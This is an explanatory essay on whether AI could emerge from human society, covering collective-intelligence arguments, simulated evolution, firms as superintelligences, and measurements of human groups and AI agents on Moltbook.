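# Could artificial intelligence arise from human social evolution? Slow evolution, fast computers and simulated people

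## Three ways in which AI might arise from human society

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) briefly defines artificial intelligence (AI) as "non-biological intelligence". People usually think of it as a program built by engineers at a company. The only process known to have produced general intelligence without a designer is the one that led to humans. It took a few billion years of biological evolution, then a far shorter period in which people learned from one another and accumulated languages, tools, laws and sciences. Biologists, computer scientists and philosophers have therefore asked whether AI could also arise from that process, either because human society is itself becoming an intelligence or because a computer could run the process again.

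Three different proposals go under this description, and discussions often slide from one to another.

One way is for human society itself to gradually become an intelligence. A firm or a state can already do things that nobody inside it could do alone, an ability that researchers call collective intelligence. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the wider economy. As organisations adopt computers, and then AI systems, their abilities grow until, the argument goes, the whole counts as a mind. The three writers, who work in a Google research team, expect billions of people and an even larger number of AI programs to form a society whose intelligence grows "like a city". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues,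 2026) discusses a related idea. It lists four paths from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at the human level, to superintelligence, a system more capable than large organisations of humans, and one of those paths is through large collectives of AI programs. The society route involves a real society rather than a simulated one, and it unfolds in real time.

A different proposal is to rerun biological evolution inside a computer. Programmers would set up an artificial world, fill it with simple creatures that reproduce and vary, and wait for minds to appear. Jeff Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019) describes natural evolution as a remarkably simple algorithm that began with simple problems and had no goal of producing intelligence. Evolution also took an enormous amount of computation, and Clune asks whether a program could capture its key ingredients without "a planet-sized computer".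 Versions of this proposal differ mainly in how much of nature they keep. Thomas Kwa's 2022 essay *Can we simulate human evolution to create a somewhat aligned AGI?* starts with the extreme case, in which someone with infinite computing power and perfect knowledge of the past could simulate human evolution exactly. Since nobody has either, Kwa suggests keeping only the features of human evolution that mattered for the result. These might include pair-bonding between mates and the genes that determine the brain's architecture.

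The last proposal skips the evolution of the brain and starts with simulated people, which are computer models meant to answer or act as a particular or typical human would. If many of them interacted in a program running a thousand times faster than real time, they would have a thousand years to argue, invent and found institutions in one real year. They might be whole brain emulations, which are hypothetical software copies of particular brains made from detailed scans, or language models playing the part of people, which already exist. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions social scientists who use AI programs to simulate how individuals and groups behave.

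The three routes are easy to confuse. Kwa's limiting case combines two of them: evolution yields simulated humans, who then think for thousands of subjective years. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI programs compete, cooperate and learn from each other in populations, through mechanisms borrowed from both biological evolution and human culture. Combining routes is fine, but people then treat evidence for one as evidence for another. For example, the fact that markets pool knowledge well doesn't show that a computer can evolve a brain, and simulating a villager with little computation doesn't reduce the computation that evolution needs.

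### Selection in nature, in culture and in a computer

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that lead to more surviving offspring become more common. It needs little to start. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry, the conditions proposed by the biologist Richard Lewontin and later authors include variation, inheritance and reproduction. Suppose some wolves in a pack have longer legs than others, pups tend to inherit their parents' leg length, and the longer-legged wolves catch prey that the others narrowly miss. They raise more pups, so the next generation has slightly longer legs on average. Over many generations the species changes, although no wolf planned it and there was no target leg length.

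Selection can also act on groups. Biologists call it a major evolutionary transition when separate units of life combine into a larger unit on which selection then acts, as cells did when they formed animals. Some supporters of the society route think humanity is going through such a transition. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues think the origin of language was arguably one, though they note that people still move freely between overlapping groups and have not fused into separate "super-organisms".

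Cultural evolution is change over time in the knowledge, skills and norms that people learn from one another. It can happen without new births, as when a fisherman copies a neighbour's better net in an afternoon. Other animals have some culture too. Birds and whales, for example, pass on songs and migration routes. But humans seem to be alone in using language and active teaching to accumulate learned information over many generations, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues write. The psychologist Michael Tomasello calls this the "cultural ratchet". Each generation starts from where the last one stopped, so no individual has to work everything out again.

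Evolutionary search is a computer method that imitates selection. A program varies a set of candidate solutions, scores them, keeps the best and repeats. Suppose the candidates are strings of 20 bits, each a 0 or a 1, and the target is twenty 1s. There are 2²⁰ such strings, a little over a million, so blind guessing takes about a million guesses on average. An evolutionary program instead starts from one random string, which will match the target in about ten places. It makes 50 copies, giving each bit in each copy a 1-in-20 chance of flipping, and counts how many places each copy has right. Most copies are no better than the parent, but about a quarter will probably have eleven or twelve places right, and the best copy becomes the parent of the next generation. If no copy beats the parent, the parent stays. The program typically reaches the target in about ten generations, or some 500 scorings.

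The search is faster because it keeps partial successes. Scoring the candidates, called fitness evaluation, takes almost no computation in this toy example. In a serious search it is usually the step that takes the most, because the computer may have to simulate a whole life to score one candidate.

The toy also differs from nature in that a programmer chose the target and a central program decides which strings reproduce. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) classes such methods as artificial selection, like dog breeding. The paper contrasts them with programs that copy themselves and survive or disappear without being scored from outside. Work on such programs goes back to Darwin, a program at Bell Labs in 1961. "Rerunning evolution" could mean either approach. Artificial selection requires someone to know how to score intelligence,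 while self-copying programs avoid that requirement but aren't guaranteed to evolve intelligence.

### Gradient descent, FLOP and FLOPS

Most AI today comes from another method altogether. A neural network is a large set of simple processing units joined by connections, and each connection has a numerical strength, its weight. Gradient descent is the standard way to train such a network. The training software measures the network's error on some examples, computes for every weight the direction of change that reduces the error, and moves every weight a small step that way:

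new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

Suppose a model has a single weight, *w*, and the error is (*w* − 3)². At *w* = 0 the slope is −6, so with a step size of 0.1 the weight moves to 0.6. There the slope is −4.8, and the next step takes the weight to 1.08. Further steps bring it closer to 3, where the error is zero. Training a large model adjusts billions of weights at once in the same way.

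Evolutionary search makes random changes and then tests which of them helped. Gradient descent uses one round of measurement to work out which direction to change every weight, and this is largely why engineers prefer it where they can use it. But it needs an error that changes smoothly as the weights change. The string of bits has no slope to follow, because each bit must be either 0 or 1, and whether a creature lives or dies has no obvious slope either.

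Both methods require computation, which is described using two similar abbreviations. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers, and the total work in a computation is measured in FLOP. FLOPS, with a capital S, means floating-point operations per second and measures a machine's speed. A computer that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOPS for a day performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Ten such computers could finish the job in a tenth of the time if the work divides evenly among them, but the number of FLOP would be the same. Rerunning evolution would therefore take some total number of FLOP, and the FLOPS available would affect how long it took.

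### How engineers made today's AI

The AI systems that people use in 2026 are mostly large language models, which are neural networks trained on text, and related models that also handle images and sound. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers build them. Developers first collect an immense number of examples from the internet, then clean and filter them. In pre-training, the network works through billions or trillions of examples, and the training software adjusts the network's weights when it makes mistakes. A language model's task is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. In post-training, which follows, developers reward the model for answers that people prefer or, in mathematics and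 programming, for answers that a computer can check.

Nearly all of the raw material for large AI models came from human culture. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, say that these models owe their success less to algorithms than to libraries, the Web, and the tens of thousands of people whom companies employ to rate the models' answers. Evans and colleagues call language models the cultural ratchet "made computationally active".

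Human society did produce AI, then, but by design. Engineers chose the form of the network, the data and the measure of error, and gradient descent adjusted the network to reduce that error. They did not select among people, or among simulated creatures, until an intelligence appeared. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) counts language models among the products of cultural evolution. That is fair, but steam engines are products of cultural evolution in the same sense, and this classification puts the models on none of the three routes. Current work does use evolutionary search, for instance to find faster ways of multiplying matrices, as Genewein and colleagues mention. That is a search for better algorithms, using models that engineers had already trained in the usual way.

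Farrell and colleagues also conclude that language models are no more intelligent agents than library card catalogues were. Their account of where the models' knowledge came from still holds, but this conclusion has held up less well. Genewein and colleagues give examples of what AI systems have done since then that no card catalogue does. The systems have constructed a proof about the equations of fluid flow that mathematicians had long failed to find, and have moved a program of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

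Additional software turned text predictors into systems that can act. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes AI agents as able to make plans to achieve goals, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and interact with their environment with little or no human oversight. A language-model agent works in a loop. The model receives a goal and writes a next step, such as a web search. The surrounding software carries out the step and adds the result to the text that the model reads, and the model then writes another step. Developers also give the agent a memory and a computer to work on. When many agents interact in a shared environment, with or without assigned roles, they form an agent society. Such agents could become members of the mixed society that Evans and colleagues foresee, or inhabitants of a simulated one.

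### Time, cost, fidelity and values

Whether any of the routes could lead to AI, and to AI that people would want, depends on a few questions that matter more for some routes than for others.

The three routes differ most obviously in how long they would take. Institutions change over years and centuries, and nobody can speed up the real world. A rerun of evolution would have to cover an enormous stretch of natural history, though it might go faster than nature did. Kwa notes that humans take about 20 years to grow up and have children, while a program could probably load memories straight into a newborn creature. It is unclear how much of evolution's slowness could be removed in this way. The appeal of a society of simulated people is its speed, so it matters a great deal whether that society could progress by thinking alone or would have to wait for something outside the computer.

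Cost is also a problem, especially for the rerun. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman examined the argument that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers, who can plan, should manage it too. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018) quotes their point that if the engineers mean to copy evolution, the argument also requires that enough computing power to repeat the relevant part of evolution become available soon. Even if people could afford a rerun, they might not choose to pay for it. Kwa thinks they might agree to pay three times the cost of ordinary training for a safer result, but perhaps not a thousand times.

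Fidelity is about how good the copy has to be. Every shortcut that reduces the computation needed to rerun evolution also makes the rerun less like the original. One reader replied to Kwa that if gradient descent replaces evolution, something simpler replaces DNA and a video game replaces the ancestral environment, the result is just training a neural network and hoping for the best. Simulated people may not behave as real people do, especially in situations that the data behind them do not cover. The society route has no original to copy, but it is uncertain whether a civilisation full of machines would be one mind with its own aims or a great many minds in close touch.

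The hardest question may be whether the result would share human values. AI researchers use the term alignment for the degree to which an AI system's aims and conduct fit what people intend or value. Alignment was Kwa's reason for considering a rerun. Nobody knows how to write human values into a machine, but human evolution and culture produced them once, and something similar might produce something close. Kwa put the chance that this was a good idea at less than 20%. The answer depends mainly on how sensitive values are to the history that produced them. Losing a single item might ruin a list of what people care about, but a slightly different evolutionary history might still lead to creatures with much the same concerns. It might not if human values depend on many accidents that nobody can identify. On the society route, having members who are at least partly human may not be enough.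 A market also consists of people, but, as Farrell and colleagues point out, its prices may leave out the harm that carbon emissions do.

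## Arguments that a society can itself become an intelligence

People compared societies to living bodies long before there were computers. *The Global Superorganism* (Heylighen, 2007) traces the comparison back at least to Aristotle and notes that it greatly inspired the founders of sociology, such as Auguste Comte and Herbert Spencer. It treats the army as the immune system and the government as the brain. Later sociologists mostly gave the comparison up, partly because it made people sound like cells in the service of a totalitarian state. Computer networks brought it back because they look rather like a nervous system.

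### Networks that "wake up"

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four ways in which technology might produce intelligence greater than a human's. One was that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up". Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he thought the Internet might be the first to reach it.

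His evidence was modest. He believed that the computer systems of the time would have broken down under their own complexity without Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups where administrators helped one another. He also imagined meeting software that would treat a team as a "combination organism", keep it on topic and separate members' knowledge from their egos. In both examples, people solve problems together better than they could alone. The examples don't explain what it would mean for a network to wake up, or how anyone would notice.

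Vinge wrote that if his prediction failed, hardware would stop improving because people could not automate the work of designing it. The world would then have very powerful machines but no runaway growth in intelligence. Hardware has kept improving, and Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year over six decades. But the large gains in machine intelligence since 1993 came from training neural networks, and nobody has reported a network of people and computers becoming an intelligence in its own right.

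Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, offers more of a mechanism. He defines the global brain as the "distributed intelligence" that emerges from all the people and machines interacting via the Internet. His history of the idea, *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, groups other writers by whether they pictured a social organism, a universal store of knowledge or a new level of consciousness. A store of knowledge need not be conscious, so evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

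Heylighen's own argument starts from autopoiesis, or self-production. A living cell is a network of chemical processes that keeps making its own parts. Society does something similar, since people use tools to make more tools and to raise more people. Heylighen thinks only global society is fully autopoietic, because every firm or country depends on people, goods and knowledge from outside. He argues that a society need not reproduce to count as alive, just as a person without children is still alive.

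A slime mould also produces itself, so being alive in this sense is far from being intelligent. The step to intelligence depends on the nervous system. Heylighen argues that as trade and communication speed up, society becomes less stable and has to process more information, and that a worldwide computer network that can sense, learn and decide will develop to do this. The argument explains why a society would benefit from such a network, but it doesn't show that the network would work as one mind, or that it would develop at all, since societies often fail to develop things they need.

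In 1995 Heylighen and Donald Campbell concluded that humanity could not yet count as a superorganism, according to Principia Cybernetica's *References on the Global Brain / Superorganism*, a reading list from researchers in the field. The obstacle they described in *Selection of Organization at the Social Level* (1995) was that people who cooperate also keep competing with each other. Unlike a sterile worker ant, which has no descendants of its own to favour, an employee has children, savings and a career to think about, and can do well while the firm does badly.

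### What a major transition would require

Biologists disagree about whether humans are going through a major evolutionary transition like the one that turned single cells into animals. If they are, comparing a society to an organism is more than a figure of speech. *Multilevel Selection Theory and Major Evolutionary Transitions* argues that a group becomes a higher-level organism when selection between groups outweighs selection within them, and that this has probably happened in human evolution. Suppose selfish people do best within every village, but villages that share food survive famines in which selfish villages die out. If famines are frequent enough, sharing spreads, and villages begin to behave as units.

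Even supporters think the process is unfinished. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* concedes that selection within human groups still takes place. Stephen Stearns (2007) raised the doubt in the title of his paper, *Are We Stalled Part Way Through a Major Evolutionary Transition*. Daniel McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition*, questions whether the human transition has gone very far, or is even the same sort of change as the others. One of his reasons is that in other transitions the parts become simpler as the whole takes over. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues mention social insects, whose specialised castes have smaller brains, and cells that cannot survive outside their organ. McShea finds little evidence that humans have been simplified in this way. An accountant who leaves a firm, for example, can still cook, bring up children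 and start another firm.

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Paul Rainey asks what it would take for humans and AI together to become a new kind of individual. Biologists usually recognise two ways a new kind of individual can form. Related units can stay together, as the cells of an animal do, or unrelated ones can merge, as two microbes did to form the complex cell that animals and plants descend from. Rainey adds an "autogenic" transition, in which a lineage makes a new component itself and later generations inherit it. His closest biological precedent is the peroxisome, a small compartment that cells build from their own proteins and that daughter cells reliably inherit even though it has no DNA.

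Whatever the starting point, Rainey's test is whether the combination reproduces, varies and passes on its variations. Beaver dams fail this test because, although they affect which beavers survive, beavers have to keep building them afresh. Language comes closer, because every child acquires one, but it has no evolutionary interests apart from those of its speakers.

Rainey sees several ways for AI to meet or fail the test. A powerful AI system might coordinate human affairs, last a long time, learn from its users and influence which people had the most children. But if it didn't reproduce, only the people would be evolving by natural selection. AI systems might instead reproduce and evolve independently, then become partners with humans, much as the ancestors of the complex cell became partners with each other. Or people might inherit AI. Rainey's deliberately simple example is a rule that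 everyone must have an AI device, which parents pass on to their children. If some families' devices helped them raise more children, those combinations of family and device would become more common, and selection would act on the pair.

AI in 2026 most resembles the system that coordinates without reproducing. Developers retrain and replace models, and the models already influence people's lives, but children do not inherit them in Rainey's sense. By his standard, today's mixture of people and machines is therefore not a new individual.

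Passing the test would not make society intelligent either, since a jellyfish is the product of a major transition but has no brain. Animal brains evolved through selection among many animals, but there is only one global society, so there is nothing to select between. Heylighen's childless aunt has a brain only because she inherited it from ancestors who did have children. An intelligent global society would have to get its organisation some other way, perhaps from competition among the firms and states inside it, or from people who designed it.

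### Compounding innovation

Even if a society cannot evolve as a unit, it might keep getting more intelligent through interactions between its members. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues make the most detailed argument for this. They begin with the limits of data. An algorithm trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which showed light behaving as a wave, could not have predicted the result. A program that learns by acting can produce new data, but in a small, unchanging world it soon settles into a routine and sees nothing new.

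Evolution and human culture did not settle down like that. They went through what the paper calls compounding innovation, in which using a skill changes the world and so creates something new to learn. For example, a farmer who invents a better plough grows a surplus, which attracts thieves. The farmer then needs a lock, though nobody had to decide to explore that problem.

The paper names three drivers of this process. The first is collective living, in which individuals affect each other without needing to know each other. The second is crowding, which pushes some animals to find new food. The third is arms races, as when faster cheetahs lead to faster gazelles, which lead to faster cheetahs. But arms races can stop producing new strategies. In two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, skilled play narrows to a few strategies that beat each other in a cycle, as in rock,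 paper, scissors.

Social relationships are another driver. Once animals recognise each other as individuals, they can return favours, form alliances, cheat and learn to detect cheats. They can also copy each other, which usually takes less effort than inventing, but if almost everyone copies, there is little new to copy.

The last driver is the major transition. A larger unit can change the incentives of its members so that they all escape a bad situation that none could escape alone. Suppose every fishing crew would gain if all of them fished less, but any crew that cut back by itself would go broke. A government that fines overfishing makes restraint the better choice for every crew. The danger is that the members tend to become simpler and less inventive, because simple members are easier to control than clever ones.

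Human culture seems to have avoided this so far. Language lets people coordinate while they keep their general abilities and move between groups. The traits that make humanity a poor superorganism may therefore help to keep it inventive, and a society that fused into a well-regulated whole might stop producing new ideas. This argument implies that a society could become more integrated without becoming more intelligent, whereas supporters of the society route tend to treat the two as the same thing.

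Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues admit that the multi-agent algorithms of the time "still fail at compounding innovation". Each mechanism had only partly succeeded on its own, and their proposal to combine them was a conjecture. AI has advanced a great deal since. Genewein and colleagues describe a loop in which models produce proofs, software and notes that help to train or assist later models. Training a model naively on its own output makes it worse, but developers can use extra computation to improve and filter the output first. This loop does compound innovation to some extent, mostly under the developers' direction. A self-sustaining culture of machines would need more than today's groups of AI agents can do. The same report says that specialisation among these agents is often superficial, and that groups of them gain mainly by working in parallel.

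### The plural intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. Vinge took the idea from him. Evans and colleagues, writing in March 2026, expect the next intelligence explosion to be plural and social. They write that most people who use the phrase are almost certainly wrong to imagine one system that improves itself.

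They argue partly from history, describing earlier jumps in intelligence as the appearance of larger social units of thinking, without any upgrade to the individual brain. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the social group, language let knowledge accumulate, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan over longer periods than any member could. In their account, AI would be the next step.

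The history may be a poor guide to machines. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that energy and anatomy limited the size of the brain, and that language relaxed those limits by letting many people store knowledge between them. Our ancestors could not grow brains ten times as large, so they had to advance by thinking in groups, but engineers can build a bigger computer. Engineers may still find that many cooperating systems work better than one, but the past does not show that they will. Writing and bureaucracy were also not major transitions by Rainey's standard, although Evans and colleagues borrow the term.

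The other part of their case comes from reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long series of steps before answering. In earlier work, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and other colleagues found that the reasoning of models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B included exchanges between different perspectives that questioned and corrected one another, a pattern they call a "society of thought". Longer reasoning alone did not explain the models' improvement. When the researchers strengthened the conversational style, accuracy on hard problems rose. Models rewarded only for correct answers also became more conversational during training.

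This is good evidence that argument helps reasoning, but weaker evidence for a society of billions, because a single network generated all the voices. If one machine can generate the whole debate, other members may be unnecessary.

Evans and colleagues nevertheless expect such debates to spread outwards. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results. A copy that got stuck could do the same. They regard Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as an early glimpse of what billions of interacting minds might become. Humans would still fill some of the roles in the system.

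Genewein and colleagues describe something similar in their June 2026 report, as part of a path to superintelligence through AI collectives. Many AI agents might form a "group agent", such as a company with no human staff, whose beliefs and aims were not simply those of its members. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed the theory behind this. A group's conclusions can differ from its members' when, for example, three directors agree to launch a product only if it is both safe and profitable, and vote on each point separately.

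| | Is it safe? | Is it profitable? | Should we launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company follows its majority judgements on safety and profit, it launches a product that two of its three directors think it should not launch. The company's reasoning is consistent, but the two directors who oppose the launch do not share it. This requires no machine, and the example does not involve superintelligence.

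Engineers might design group agents on purpose, or the agents might form through markets in which AI programs buy and sell services. Genewein and colleagues say the main uncertainty about this path is that emergence in such complex systems is "poorly understood". They also leave open whether many copies of the same language model can achieve more than the sum of their separate work, since human groups gain much of their advantage from having different members.

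### Are firms already superintelligent?

If a society can become an intelligence, large firms are the obvious candidates, because they already pool thousands of minds. Boeing, for example, designs better airliners than any one of its engineers could. States are larger still, and *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* argues that the governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company.

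*Corporations vs. superintelligences* gives the standard reply. It is a page on Arbital, a website where the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky set out many of his arguments. Firms far surpass individuals on work that divides well among many people, but on work that does not, they are about as good as their best member. If Microsoft had needed to win at the board game Go in 2010, it could have hired a very strong player, but a thousand employees conferring over each move would probably not have beaten the world champion. Garry Kasparov won a chess game against the rest of the world, whose players cooperated over the Internet. The page treats corporate strategy as closer to Go than to aircraft design.

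In a video with the title *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, Robert Miles gives a simple model of why extra people may add little. Each person suggests an idea, and the quality of ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The group keeps the best one. The average quality of the winning idea is then roughly:

| People in the group | Average quality of the best idea |
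|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 8 billion | 228 |

Miles gives lower figures, about 125 for a hundred people and 135 for a thousand, but these do not follow from the settings he describes. His main point still holds, because the first hundred people add 50 points and the next nine hundred add only 15. Real groups do worse, because people who work together tend to have similar ideas and somebody has to recognise the best idea. When the program AlphaGo played the world-class player Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in one game looked like a mistake to expert commentators but turned out to be more or less the winning move. A committee of human players would almost certainly have rejected it.

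Speed also limits firms. Miles distinguishes throughput, the amount of work done in a year, from latency, the time one piece of work takes from start to finish. A firm can have enormous throughput, but its latency is never lower than that of its slowest necessary member and can be far higher.

AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* uses Nick Bostrom's distinction between systems that think faster than people, systems that combine many minds, and systems that think better. Firms come closest to the second kind, though Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for systems much more powerful than any present human group. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight in a thousand years of dog life, and one can ask the same about a million dogs working together.

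Later events complicate the Go example for both sides. In 2010 no firm could have won by pooling players, but by 2016 researchers at a firm had built AlphaGo. If a firm may use whatever it invents, its abilities have no obvious limit. Genewein and colleagues don't allow this when they compare humans with superintelligence, because otherwise humans could pass any test by first inventing a superintelligence. That seems right, since AlphaGo itself played the superhuman Go, even though the firm deserves credit for building it.

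A reader of the AISafety.info article made the more radical objection that many human-level minds, organised cleverly enough, might imitate a greater one. This is correct in principle, because people with pencils could carry out any computer program, even one that none of them understood. But a language model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion operations to produce one token. If all 8 billion people on Earth each did one operation every ten seconds, made no errors and lost no time passing results around, each token would take more than four minutes. The members' intelligence therefore sets no absolute limit on the group's, but people calculate and communicate too slowly for this method to be useful.

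### What AI members would change

Most of these limits come from the human brain and from speech, so they need not apply to a firm of AI agents. The table compares the limits that Arbital and Miles describe with the changes that Genewein and colleagues expect.

| Limit on a human organisation | What AI members could change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| People exchange ideas slowly, through speech and writing | Agents could share large amounts of data, and identical ones could share what they learn directly | Coordination still takes effort, and more of it as groups grow |
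| No member thinks faster than a person | Faster computers could run the agents faster | Experiments and factories still take physical time |
| Leaders must recognise a good idea | Better models could judge better ideas | Nobody has a quick, general way to score work beyond the human level |
| A firm cannot redesign its employees' brains | Engineers or AI systems could rewrite an agent's code | Improvement may become harder as the easy gains run out |

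An AI chief executive could talk to every employee at once, which would remove much of the need for middle managers. Specialisation might also free resources for further specialisation. As Genewein and colleagues remark, Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for food.

The reply is strong, but it fits an all-machine company better than the mixed society that Evans and colleagues describe. If a decision must wait for a human judge, voter or manager, the whole system can move no faster than that person. A mixed society can speed up by leaving fewer decisions to people, or it can keep people in charge and accept the delay, which may be well worth it for some decisions.

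The reply also assumes that capable AI already exists. Genewein and colleagues start from human-level AI, and Evans and colleagues start from language models that companies have already trained. In both cases, human society turns into an artificial intelligence only after somebody has built one. The arguments explain where AI comes from less well than they explain how it might become more powerful.

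### Capability, agency or a way of describing society

People on both sides of this debate can agree on every fact about Boeing and still disagree about whether it is "intelligent", because the word covers several claims.

If the claim that a society can be an intelligence is about capability, it makes three measurable predictions. Groups will solve problems that their best member cannot, better communication will increase this advantage, and the advantage will shrink on tasks that cannot be divided. Whether a group counts as superhuman depends on what it is compared with. Boeing's ability to design aircraft is superhuman compared with that of one engineer. Genewein and colleagues set a far higher standard for superintelligence. It must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth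 of the time. No ordinary firm could meet this standard, because it is defined by exceeding what a very large human organisation can do.

If a society is an agent, it should pursue aims of its own that outlast a complete change of members, and it should sometimes act on them against its members' wishes. Firms provide some evidence of this, as when Apple pushed out its founder, Steve Jobs. But the agency is weak. Arbital notes that companies sometimes act as though they want to survive and sometimes as though their executives are lazy, and that employees will not go to any lengths to save the firm. A board would be unlikely to approve a plan that killed its own members. AI members might have no such personal interests, which could make a company's agency much stronger. Agency can also vary separately from capability. For example, a market can process a great deal of information without having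 any aims, while a small cult can have definite aims but little ability to achieve them.

The remaining possibility is that calling society intelligent only redescribes what everyone already knows. Heylighen comes close to accepting this when he writes that whether society is strictly a superorganism matters less than whether it is useful to model it as one. On that reading, the idea implies no predictions by itself and should be judged by the forecasts people make with it. In a 2007 paper, he forecast an automated network for distributing goods, an immune system for computers, and a worldwide consensus on values and standards. Software that detects and blocks attacks is now ordinary, but there is no sign of a consensus on values. Someone who saw the world as billions of people trading and quarrelling could have predicted the security software just as easily, and would probably have been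 less hopeful about the consensus.

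## What groups of people and AI agents have been observed to do

If a society can do more than its members can, researchers should be able to measure the difference. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, write the condition as an inequality:

g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x)

Here *x* is a task and fᵢ(x) is what member *i* produces when working on it alone. The group's output, *g*, depends on its *n* members and on *I*, the way they interact. The group shows collective intelligence if its output is better than its best member's. Suppose five students take a test alone and score 40, 45, 50, 55 and 70. If they then take a similar test together and score 65, they have beaten their average of 52 but have not shown collective intelligence, because the best student scored 70 alone.

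Adding members, or making them cleverer, does not guarantee success. Even two million agents are still working separately if they never read each other's work. Li and colleagues also require that nobody has given the group a hierarchy or a protocol, because they want to know whether collective intelligence appears by itself. Boeing would fail this requirement however good its aircraft were, so it makes sense to apply it only to groups that nobody has organised.

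### Small groups of people

People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on most others, and psychologists summarise this tendency as general intelligence. The best-known measurements of human groups are in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), in which Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for the same pattern.

In one study, 40 groups of three people worked together for up to five hours, solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single statistical factor, which the researchers called *c*, accounted for 43% of the variation in scores. At the end, each group played checkers against a computer. Success at checkers had a correlation of 0.52 with *c* (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one),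 0.18 with the members' average intelligence and 0.13 with the intelligence of the cleverest member. With only 40 groups, the last two correlations could not be distinguished from zero. A second study, of 152 groups with two to five members, had similar results using a building-design task.

Groups had a higher *c* when their members were good at judging people's feelings from photographs of their eyes. They had a lower *c* when a few people did most of the talking. Groups with more women also did better, apparently because the women in the sample scored higher on the photograph test.

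But a high *c* does not show that a group beats its best member. A group could outscore every other group on every task and still do worse than its cleverest member would have done alone. Li and colleagues cite this research for their definition, although it measured whether the same groups do well across tasks. *Collective intelligence in teams* treats research on *c* and research on "synergy", roughly the gain from working together, as separate.

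Other psychologists doubt that *c* exists. Credé and Howardson argued that the evidence was not yet sufficient, and Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied to them in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. A later review, *g versus c*, pooled the studies that had used *c* to predict how groups did on a later task. The average correlation was 0.26, half the figure for checkers, so *c* accounted for about 7% of the differences between groups. The members' average intelligence was an even weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.06. But nearly all of these studies came from Woolley and collaborators, and independent attempts to reproduce the factor had partly or completely failed. Bates and Gupta, who did find a strong common factor, thought it simply reflected the intelligence of the individual members.

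The largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor, *c*. How a group worked together predicted *c* best, and was about twice as important as individual skill, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021). Woolley co-wrote the analysis, so it was not an independent check. A different team's study, *High-performing teams*, found that none of the three original correlates (turn-taking, reading emotions and the share of women) was significantly related to collective intelligence. Supporters of *c* are still working out what it consists of. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) found that a model with three factors under the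 general one fitted the data well.

I'm not confident that groups have an overall intelligence in the way that individual people do. I'm much more confident that the way people interact affects what they achieve together. This matters for societies of machines, where there can be almost no interaction.

### Two million agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, had over two million registered agents when Li and colleagues tested it in April 2026. The researchers added accounts that looked like ordinary agents, used them to post tasks with known answers, and left the other agents to discuss the tasks.

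The hardest tasks were 2,158 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, such as how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The discussion as a whole reached the right answer on three of the questions (0.14%). Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% correctly and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%. The discussion did worse mainly because 98.4% of the posts received no comments.

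On the 35 questions that did draw comments, the discussions got three right (8.6%), against five (14.3%) and seven (20.0%) for the two models. These are too few to support much of a conclusion. When the researchers ran GPT-5.2 on the same questions for another comparison, it also got three right. However, they had switched off both models' step-by-step reasoning, which probably lowered their scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 15 of the 35 correctly.

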